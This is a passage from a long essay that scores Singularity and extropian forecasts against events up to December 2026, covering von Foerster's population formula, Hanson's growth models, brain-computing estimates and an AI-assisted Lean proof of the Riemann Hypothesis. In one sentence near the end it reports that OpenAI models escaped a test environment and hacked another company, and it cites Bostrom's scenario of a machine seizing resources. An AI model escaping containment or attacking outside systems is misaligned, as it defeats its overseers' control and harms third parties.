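The best-known test of a hyperbolic formula concerns population. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and two students published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that nearly all the growth fitted one formula, in which population equalled 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, with that number raised to the power 0.99. The typical error was 7 per cent. Because the power is close to 1, population should double each time half the remaining time passes.

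Most species' populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster suggested that humans are different because they can talk, and so form ever larger coalitions against nature. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) attributes human population growth to the loop between population and technology that the Extropians' FAQ also describes.

Von Foerster and his two colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted the date of infinite population to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They were having fun. Their best fit was about 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out that the chosen day was also von Foerster's 115th birthday. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's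 papers and found that an early version had humanity "choke" to death on that day, while the published version had our great-great-grandchildren "squeezed to death". Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never explained the trick with the date, but he was serious about wanting a deliberate limit on births, which he called a "peoplo-stat".

The formula and the population, in billions, compare as follows:

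| Middle of year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The joke forecast was fairly accurate for thirty years. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby reported in *Science* that world population was "Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the same of 1994. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts the turning point at about 1993, whereas Sandberg writes that the population has not fitted the curve since 1970. The earlier date refers to the growth rate and the later one to the population's size. The formula required annual growth of 1.7 per cent in 1970, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 2.7 per cent in 1990, and actual growth fell below the required rate during the 1970s. But the population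 was already above the curve, so it stayed above it for another two decades.

The immediate cause was a fall in births. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says the growth rate peaked within a few years of the paper. According to *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, the economist Javier Birchenall finds no fault with the mathematics but thinks von Foerster mistook temporary demographic changes for a universal law. The paper itself contained a hint of this, a calculation by the same formula that placed the first human some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

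A feedback loop of this kind can therefore last for many centuries and then fail at a step nobody was paying attention to. Food production kept pace with population, as von Foerster had predicted, but richer parents stopped having more children. This is strong evidence against assuming that a trend will continue because it fits past data well. It is weaker evidence against the Singularity because, as Alexander goes on to suggest, AI might restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers.

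Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that researchers gathered in a Viennese palace on the appointed day for a "Doomsday Conference", with superintelligent computers and killer robots on the agenda.

### Milestones and the choice of what to plot

Alexander Chislenko noticed that forecasters keep plotting whatever is about to peak, and von Foerster's paper fits that pattern closely. Chislenko thought an extrapolated trend should not be called a law unless someone understood the mechanism behind it. He once worked out with his young son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

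He also doubted that any single resource could stand for progress as a whole. Some problems are solved once there is enough computing power, some benefit from every further increase, and others, such as weather forecasting in his view, had stopped benefiting. Weather forecasts have improved a good deal since then, partly because of faster computers, which shows that it is no easier to tell when a trend has ended than to tell whether it will last.

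Ray Kurzweil tried to base his argument on a general process rather than on one quantity. According to his "law of accelerating returns", biological and technological evolution both use the methods they have already produced to create better ones, so progress is exponential. Success then attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases. When one method reaches its limits, another takes its place.

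Sandberg pointed out that Kurzweil's equations for the law of accelerating returns leave out part of the feedback that the law implies. In the equations, knowledge grows in proportion to the resources available for computing, but those resources grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of how much knowledge there is. Knowledge therefore grows as a double exponential, which is very fast but never reaches infinity at a finite date. If knowledge also helped to produce the resources, it would.

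He defended the milder result in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge. He reasoned that doubling the number of people on the internet doubles the number it serves but raises its value to each of them only logarithmically. He also thought infinite knowledge was too unlikely to accept. These are sensible reasons to doubt a prediction of infinite knowledge, but they do not measure how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the growth of knowledge.

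Kurzweil used lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, as evidence. The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled such a list from several sources and concluded that complexity follows a huge S-curve, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and found that the rate of major change doubles every decade. Modis replied angrily that the data points were not independent and that Kurzweil's method was unsound. Others have found the pattern they were looking for in less data. Gerald Hawkins fitted an equation for human "mindsteps" to five points and obtained an infinite number of them by about 2053. David LePoire applied S-curves to the history of physics and put its midpoint at 1925, which would mean that physics reached its Singularity about a century ago.

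Sandberg objects that all such lists favor recent events, because people know and care more about them. Suppose a historian picks ten milestones from the last hundred years, ten from the thousand years before that and ten from the ten thousand years before those. The average gap shrinks from 1,000 years to 100 and then to 10, which looks like rapid acceleration on a graph. The same pattern would appear even if important events had occurred at a constant rate. Some of the acceleration in these lists is surely real, since more happens in a world of billions of people than in one of a few million. But we can't estimate its strength from the gaps without knowing how many older events the lists omit.

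### Hanson's economics of fast growth

Economic output is a better quantity to plot, because it counts ordinary goods as well as memorable inventions. In a 1998 paper, Robin Hanson asked what it would take for output to grow as fast as computing power. He treated growth as a market for investment, in which inventors and businesses offer projects and savers decide how much to put into them, saving more when the return is higher.

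In his model, the fraction of capital that goes into making more capital has a limit. Far below the limit, better technology mainly leads people to save more, and returns hardly change. Near the limit, people have little more to save, so returns and growth can shoot up. With Hanson's estimates of patience, caution about risk and population growth, and his admittedly arbitrary assumption that investors keep half the benefit of their projects, the figures come out like this:

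| Fraction of capital reinvested | Yearly return on the worst project | Yearly growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (his estimate for 1995) | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

The middle column is the difficult one. "The worst project" means the least attractive investment that anyone still thinks worth making, such as a car park or a hairdresser's shop. To bring about a Singularity in this model, a technology has to improve almost every form of capital at once. Making a few projects wildly profitable is not enough, because competitors rush into those early and use up most of the extra profit in the race to be first.

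Bottlenecks make it harder for progress to speed itself up. Hanson observed that even if power stations produced electricity for free, customers would still pay most of their bills, because most of the price covers delivery. Cheap computers were of limited use in 1998 without people who understood both computers and the business that had bought them, and training such people took as long as ever. He did not believe any one technology could push the economy into the fast growth mode quickly, though all new technologies together might do it in about 150 years.

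Hanson was less sceptical about intelligent machines. In another 1998 paper, which Sandberg summarises, he distinguished machines that help workers from machines that replace them. Machines that help raise the demand for skilled people. But as intelligent machines become cheaper, they take over one job after another, and human wages fall along with the price of computers. Factories can build machine workers on demand, whereas people take twenty years to grow up. In this model growth becomes at least ten times faster, with output doubling in months, and the switch could take only a few years. A machine that can do almost any job is useful broadly enough to meet the requirement that every earlier invention failed. Hanson's two papers are therefore compatible, and they leave the burden of proof on anyone who claims that such a machine is near.

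A third line of research led him to expect a sudden change for a different reason. He fitted the output of the human economy over two million years with three exponential modes: hunting, when output doubled every 224,000 years, farming, when it doubled every 909 years, and industry, when it doubled every 6.3 years. This fitted the data better than a hyperbolic curve. On this account, the economy grew at a steady rate for long periods rather than accelerating smoothly, and each of the two switches between modes took less time than a single doubling had taken before.

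Kling quotes the 2008 article in which Hanson extended the pattern. If the next switch resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson put the current doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years and calculated that it would shrink to between a week and a month. But those factors would shrink 15 years to between three weeks and three months. The range of a week to a month follows only from the 6.3-year doubling time of the fitted industrial mode, which the world economy as a whole has not reached.

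There are also only two past switches to extrapolate from. Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2* treats them as a declining series, with a factor of 250 for farming, 60 for industry and therefore perhaps 15 for the next switch. The economy would then double every year, which is still astonishing but much closer to More's Surge. Two numbers are too few to show whether the factor is constant or shrinking, or whether there will be a third switch at all. Hanson complained that *IEEE Spectrum* had printed his opening too boldly. The published version had him "expect" a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, when he had written in his last draft only that one "may" follow.

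### Whether ideas get harder to find

In the passage Kling quotes, Hanson says two opposing forces affect growth in every era. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up. Believers in a Singularity tend to focus on the effect of a larger economy, whereas Hanson had focused on the depletion of easy ideas in the 1998 debate.

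He asked readers to imagine an engineer who redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, then uses the added intelligence to do it again. If each further 1 per cent is equally hard, the engineer's intelligence explodes. But a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further years of study bring less and less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average scores on intelligence tests rose throughout the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers more capable for decades, yet chips had only improved at the usual pace of Moore's Law, because designing them had become harder too.

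Chip designers are Yudkowsky's best example, since better chips did help to produce the next ones. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Economists often cite the estimate as evidence that progress is running down, but Yudkowsky's argument about machines that run on their own chips fails only if the increase reaches 100 per cent, so that each doubling needs twice as much research as the last. At 15 per cent, the date at which his progression reaches infinity moves from four years away to a little under five.

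The rest of the economy looks very different. Bloom and his colleagues found that American research as a whole becomes half as productive about every 13 years. On their estimates, each doubling of the economy's productivity takes more than eight times as much research as the last. If productivity and the effective number of researchers doubled together, growth would slow. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with a runaway in computing, but it is strong evidence against one in the rest of the economy unless machines increase the amount of research far faster than they increase output.

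### The direct test: AI research done by AI

When Moravec's equations came up on the Extropians list in November 1999, Hanson complained that such exercises reinvent fifty years of economics. He wrote that anyone can write down equations in which growth does or doesn't become infinite at a finite date, and that the best guide is to start from those that already explain past growth. Growth depends on several inputs, such as people, equipment and knowledge. Each has an exponent below 1, so increasing it alone brings diminishing returns, but if the exponents add up to more than 1, increasing all the inputs together brings increasing returns. Hanson's test for a fundamental change in the economy was whether it moves the total from below 1 to above it, or the reverse.

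An example with invented numbers shows how AI could speed progress up enough for a Singularity. Let the exponents be 0.5 for researchers, 0.4 for equipment and 0.3 for existing knowledge. A growing economy can keep adding equipment and knowledge, but the number of people is roughly fixed, so only 0.4 and 0.3 count towards the feedback. Their total is 0.7, which makes growth slower than exponential. If machines can do the researchers' work, the economy can add to that as well. With the same exponents, the total then rises to 1.2, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

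Researchers and companies have begun to measure whether AI speeds up the kind of work that produces AI. In a 2025 experiment, the evaluation group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI systems have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about present tools, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to be careful with self-reported figures.

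In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. It has also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, which is more credible because it is less flattering.

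The two findings are more compatible than they seem. If AI did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster. Doubling the pace requires AI to remove half of the total time, a tenfold gain requires 90 per cent, and a hundredfold gain 99 per cent. In practice the gain is smaller, because people have to check the AI's work and experiments have to wait for computers to become free. A company's index could therefore climb steeply for some time while its pace of progress hardly changed, and the pace could then rise quickly as the last human tasks disappeared. The pace could also stay where it is if those last tasks turn out to be the hardest to automate.

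Even a doubled pace would not show that progress speeds itself up enough for a Singularity. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that making some kinds of work cheaper once raises output once, and growth need not be faster afterward. For progress to run away, each gain in the machines' ability must shorten the wait for the next equal gain. AI companies have also been spending far more on chips every year, which would speed up their progress even if AI did none of the research. To detect the feedback, researchers would have to hold spending constant, or subtract its effect, and see whether the waits between equal gains still became shorter.

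## The predicted dates and what happened

Until researchers measure that feedback, a cruder test is to check whether the predictions came true on time. The extropians and their allies put dates on the Singularity and on the technologies they expected to bring it about. More than half of those dates had passed by December 2026.

### The forecasts

| Who | When made | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
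|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years; he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | The 30 years ended in 2023, arguably without it; 2030 is still open |
| Drexler | 1995 | Molecular nanotechnology within 20 years | Wrong |
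| Extropians' FAQ | 1990s | Molecular nanotechnology in 10 years at the earliest, more likely 20 or 25 | Wrong |
| Peter Cochrane, British Telecom | by about 2000 | Human-level machines by 2016 | Wrong |
| Merkle | by about 2000 | Assemblers by 2020 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky | by about 2000 | The Singularity in 2010, with outer limits of 2005 and 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A brain's worth of computing for $1,000 by 2019; human-level machines by 2029 | First part wrong; second part open |
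| Extropians' FAQ | 1990s | The near edge of the Singularity in about 2035 | Open |
| Moravec | about 1998 | Human-level machines in about 2039 | Open |
| Broderick | about 2000 | The Spike in 2030, or 2050 at the latest | Open |
| Hanson | 1998 | Very fast economic growth in about a century and a half | Open |

Vinge's prediction is the hardest to score. His thirty-year deadline passed in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and nobody then had a generally superhuman machine. But he had predicted only the *means* of creating one, so a defender could argue that the means existed and that the machine itself is taking a few years longer. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from the autumn of 2026, is about as lenient. It notes that his deadline passed only a few years ago and argues that people will soon no longer be the most intelligent actors in the world.

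Every forecast whose final date has clearly passed was wrong. These failures are weaker evidence against such forecasts than their number suggests, because they mostly reflect the same fact. If no Singularity occurs before 2021, a forecast for 2010 and a forecast for 2020 both fail.

Some forecasters later revised their dates. In 1988 Moravec expected supercomputers to reach human-level intelligence by 2010, but ten years later he had moved the date to about 2040. Other enthusiasts moved theirs earlier. According to *Singularity FAQ for Dummies* (2005), a blogger's guide, the date at which computers would match the brain's speed had moved from 2035 to 2030 and then to 2020, as people noticed that chips were improving faster than expected. Broderick gave 2050 as his latest date, but the opening of his 2001 book allowed for a date as late as 2100. He warned that trends become less reliable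 the further one projects them, and in the same book he called the whole exercise "guesswork and faith".

Hanson's forecast is the most cautious. He estimated that the share of the world's capital devoted to making more capital was 7 per cent in 1750 (from very crude data), 17 per cent in 1825, 25 per cent in 1905 and 34 per cent in 1995, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point a year since 1825. In his model, growth shoots up as the share approaches 50 per cent. At that pace, the remaining 16 points would take about 160 years. This forecast extends a straight line through a few rough estimates, so it is no more reliable than one that extends an exponential curve through data from a few chips.

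### The FAQ's sum

Most of the other dates for AI rest on a comparison between computers and brains. The Extropians' FAQ has the clearest version. Krieger and colleagues reason as follows:

1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) that can fire up to 1,000 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁷ bits a second.
2. A 64-bit chip running at 300 MHz handles 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits a second.
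3. An employer can buy about 100 PCs for the cost of one engineer, which gives about 2 × 10¹² bits a second.
4. The brain is therefore ahead by a factor of 50,000, or nearly 16 doublings. If computers double in performance for their price every two years, they need about 32 years to catch up.

The FAQ predicts that the total brainpower of people and computers will begin to jump at that point. The calculation starts from 1998, the year given in the text, and gives a date of 2030. Just above it, the FAQ gives 2035 as the "most common guess" and does not explain the five-year difference.

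The surviving copy of the FAQ contains text from at least two periods. The sum probably dates from 1998, since its 300 MHz chip fits that year. But a later paragraph describes clock speeds levelling off at about 5 GHz and the industry's slow move to multiple processors, which nobody could have reported in 1998. The page's host, who signs himself "rpm", last updated it in January 2011. He signed a note on cryonics in May 2010 but left some of his changes unmarked, and he may have altered other passages too. The sum is therefore good evidence of how extropians reasoned in the late 1990s, but weaker evidence of the FAQ's exact wording.

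The number of neurons has held up well, since neuroscientists now count about 86 billion. The number of synapses per neuron was too low, probably by several times. The firing rate was much too high, because 1,000 times a second is a peak that neurons rarely approach, and many average about once a second. These errors matter because each factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate moves the date by 20 years. With the FAQ's other figures unchanged, and each computer operation counted as 32 bits, different estimates give these dates:

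| Estimate of the brain | Bits per second | Gap in 1998 | Computers catch up in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FAQ's | 10¹⁷ | 50,000 | 2030 |
| Moravec's (10¹⁴ operations a second) | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1,600 | 2019 |
| The FAQ's, with neurons firing once a second | 10¹⁴ | 50 | 2010 |
| A list member's in 2001 (2.5 × 10¹¹ operations a second) | 8 × 10¹² | 4 | 2002 |

The last estimate comes from *RE: Whats in store for 2008?*, a message to the Extropians list. It compares an engineer paid $80,000 a year with $500 computer boards that each last three years. Over that time, 500 boards cost about as much as the engineer and do twice as many calculations, so the message concludes that raw computing power was probably already cheaper than an engineer's brain. It calls this "a precondition for the singularity". Nobody knew how many calculations the brain does, and the same argument could put the crossing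 point in the past or thirty years ahead depending on the figure used.

The two-year doubling was, if anything, too slow. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in October 2022, contains 16,384 small processors that run at about 2.5 GHz and handle 32-bit numbers. By the FAQ's method, this comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ bits a second. A hundred PCs with one card each would exceed the FAQ's figure for the brain and cost roughly as much as a well-paid engineer does in a year. Computers reached that level about eight years early because engineers put thousands of processors side by side. Faster clocks alone would have given only about a twentyfold gain.

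In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that around $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020. A $699 graphics card of that year could do about 3 × 10¹³ in ordinary arithmetic, so his prediction was too high by a factor of more than 200. He was closer on supercomputers, which he expected to reach 10¹⁶ around 2010. A Japanese machine passed that speed in 2011.

The calculation leaves out software. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay, Vinge treated hardware as powerful as the brain as a precondition, which does not by itself set a date. He expected critics of machine intelligence to "have good press" until such hardware existed. Kurzweil reported that supercomputers had reached 10¹⁴ calculations a second by 2005, Moravec's estimate for the human brain, but no supercomputer that year could hold a conversation. Kurzweil wrote that the controversy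 had moved on to the algorithms.

It also leaves out learning. The FAQ compares a brain at work with a computer at work, but someone has to train the computer first. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A hundred PCs with the 2022 graphics card would have needed decades for that, even if they divided the work perfectly. The companies that trained such models spent thousands of times an engineer's salary on it rather than wait for computing to become as cheap as an engineer.

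### Artificial intelligence in December 2026

The strongest recent evidence for the AI forecasts comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians need to know this to estimate how often primes occur.

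Alpöge did not publish a paper. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the result. Volunteers had checked four things:

- The hypothesis in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, is the correct statement. Specialists had vetted it beforehand.
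- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same output file.
- The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Each step follows from the ones before. Several checkers agreed, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second checking program found no errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one machine to check another is not circular. An AI model is statistical and can produce convincing but false answers, whereas a proof-checker mechanically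 applies a few fixed rules, and several checkers written separately are unlikely to share the same bug.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's guide to it, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long on 22 November and still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it did not prove. Alpöge wrote that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, has not decided whether to pay. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* lists the institute's conditions, which include publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

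He also had a part in the discovery. By his account, he steered Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. So the result does not show that a machine can choose a great problem and solve it alone. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a competing 900-page draft proof, written without AI, for months, and mathematicians are still working through it.

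Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* lists the AI results from the six months before the proof: a solution to a well-known geometry conjecture in May, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (about the equations of fluid flow) in September and 706 further results from OpenAI in October. The extropians had expected progress too soon for three decades, but in mathematics the specialists had come to expect too little. Experienced forecasters had put the chance of another of Clay's seven Millennium problems being solved by the end of the year at 10 per cent. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050.

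AI is still far from meeting Good's definition, though, because his machine must surpass people in *all* intellectual activities. Understanding AI suggests that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed to the physical world, where no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he observed that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and carmakers have billions of hours of recordings.

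Readers answered that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless taxis already carry paying customers. Both replies are fair, but they only partly close the gap. A machine that needs billions of hours of experience to learn what a person learns in 17 years is still a far less efficient learner, and much of the work in an economy requires hands.

On this evidence, Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level machines and the end of Vinge's range both look possible. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told an NDTV conference in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, which would mean by about April 2028.

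### Assemblers, uploads and longer lives

The forecasts for nanotechnology failed more completely. The FAQ predicted desktop factories, cell-repairing robots, perfect recycling, and computers millions of times denser and faster. It also reported that Drexler thought nanotechnology would bring the Singularity much sooner than 2035. As of 2026, no general-purpose assembler exists, and no laboratory has one that is close to working. One of the most similar devices, built by chemists in Manchester in 2017, is a molecule with a movable arm that they could program to make any of four products. It worked in a solution under their control and could not build anything like itself.

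Krieger and colleagues included an explanation from Tim May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, that has held up better than the forecast. May argued that the main obstacle was money, because someone had to find profitable uses for each intermediate stage to pay for the next. He called these stages "oases of profitability". Computer chips developed this way. A leading AI processor of 2024 contains nearly 30,000 times as many transistors as a typical PC processor of 1998, and customers paid for every step of that improvement, whereas the developers of an assembler would have nothing to sell until it was finished. Technical difficulty must also have played a part, since Smalley's objections to assemblers had nothing to do with markets.

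Uploading has made progress on a very small scale. In October 2024 an international team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Other researchers used the map to build a simulation and predict which neurons respond to the taste of sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. This is a crude version of the three steps Bostrom described: scanning, modelling and running. However, the simulated neurons were highly simplified, and nobody claims that the program retains what the fly had learned.

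A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. In 2024 a team at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain that took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times as large, so a map of it at the same resolution would take up well over a billion terabytes. A map of dead tissue also doesn't record how strongly each connection works. In 2025 researchers working on mice reported that they had dealt with part of this problem by filming the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living animal before slicing up the same cubic millimetre of its brain.

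The extropians' most personal disappointment has been life extension. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122, still holds the record for the longest life. American life expectancy rose from about 76.7 years in 1998 to about 79 in 2024, a gain of roughly one month per year. To stay ahead of death, a person would need a gain of twelve months per year. Some drugs lengthen the lives of mice, but no trial has shown that any of them slows ageing in people. Hal Finney, who had argued on the list about how much humans could predict about posthumans, died of motor neurone disease in 2014, and a cryonics company froze him. Vinge died in 2024 and Broderick in 2025.

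The extropians expected these technologies to help one another, but so far only AI has helped the others. It is speeding up the tracing of neurons and the search for drugs, and it was developed without assemblers or uploads.

### Whether they were right about AI for the right reasons

Those who relied on the trend in computing power have the best claim to have been right. Companies made AI more capable largely by using more computing power, as Moravec had expected. Systems that could write fluently and program arrived within a few months of the date the FAQ's method gives for a hundred PCs matching a brain. This coincidence shouldn't count for much. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of thousands, so some version of the calculation would have given almost any year between 2002 and 2030.

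Kurzweil was right that hardware was important but mostly wrong about the software. In his book, he proposed getting the algorithms by reverse-engineering the human brain. Engineers had borrowed the rough idea of a network of neurons decades before he wrote, but they produced the abilities of today's AI by training such networks on enormous amounts of text and on problems with checkable answers, without knowing how the brain does the same things.

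Yudkowsky's seed AI theory has fared worse so far. Human researchers designed each generation of AI, with growing help from the previous one, rather than starting with a modest program that rewrote its own code until it could prove theorems. No measurement yet shows that this help has caused runaway progress, though Yudkowsky could still be right about what happens next.

Vinge's predictions compare well with what happened. He had listed a shift from deterministic programming towards methods more like biology as one sign to watch for, and training a network fits that description. He had also recommended research on teams of people and computers, which he thought would reach superhuman results more easily than machines alone. Alpöge and Claude were such a team. But Vinge thought so because the human partner would supply the hardest abilities, and Alpöge says that Claude often "outpaced" him.

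### "We're now, like, in the singularity"

Kurzweil repeated his predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Several heads of AI companies expect the Singularity sooner. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that we were "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that June that we were already "past" it and that "the takeoff has started". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes both remarks.

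The claims grew bolder in 2026. Altman said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that it would be hugely positive for the world. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". After the Riemann proof, Musk wrote: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no evidence of his own. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was more restrained,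 writing that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

These speakers know the systems well, but they also sell them. Anthropic went public in the same week as Alpöge's announcement.

Clark (2026) gave the fullest argument, in a lecture printed in *Import AI 477*. He describes the Singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and quotes Vinge's remark that old models must then be discarded. As evidence, he cites AI's results in mathematics, viruses that researchers designed with AI, largely AI-designed drugs in clinical trials, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate remotely. He concedes that research has been growing less productive for half a century, but argues that AI will reverse this. Elsewhere in the issue, he says only that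 we are in the "early stages".

His definition is close to Stiegler's, in which people try to keep up with change but cannot, and much weaker than most of the versions that extropians debated. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports the lecture's economic figures, which come from an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario modelled by Anthropic's economists. In it, the American economy grows from $30.8 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, an increase of 43 per cent in four years, or about 9 per cent a year. Even this scenario is at most a Surge in More's sense, with the economy doubling every eight years, whereas Hanson's intelligent machines would double it in months. The American economy has grown by about 9 per cent a year before, in the recovery from the Depression and during the Second World War.

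If Altman had crossed an event horizon in Vinge's sense, he would have no basis for predicting that everything beyond it will be "awesome for the world".

Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning. Understanding AI quotes him as saying that people had named this result in advance as the canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the announcement to a private company reporting that it had enriched a million tons of uranium. The best-known earlier mention is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a machine turns the solar system into computing material to attack the Riemann hypothesis. Bostrom used it as an example of a harmless-sounding goal that a powerful machine could pursue with ruinous results. Claude needed only an existing company's computers for the proof, so the problem did not require a superintelligence, but how a more powerful system would behave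 remains an open question.

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, doubts that the Singularity has begun. He accepts that AI systems can now improve parts of themselves. One program repeatedly modifies its own code and tests the result, and another has improved algorithms that help to train its underlying model. But he thinks these are like the separate chemical reactions that biologists can produce when they try to create life from simple ingredients, which are much easier to make than a whole that sustains itself. The comparison illustrates his point but doesn't prove it, because AI researchers can start from systems that already do useful research, while researchers trying to create a cell have no working version to improve. Progress could also speed up before AI is completely autonomous, since a few people directing a great many machines could be enough.

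Klainerman's other argument is about originality. AI systems improve at objectives that people give them, and he asks what objective would have led a machine from Newton's physics to Einstein's. He doesn't think finding proofs is the creative core of mathematics. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, but Évariste Galois later explained why, and it was his explanation that transformed algebra.

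Klainerman wrote before Alpöge's announcement, which now offers a way to test his argument. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann Hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Klainerman's argument will be much weaker if mathematicians find such an idea in the 17 million lines and find that Claude supplied it. But if they find known methods pushed further than any person could, he will have been right about this case.

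## Whether to wait for the Singularity, hasten it or steer it

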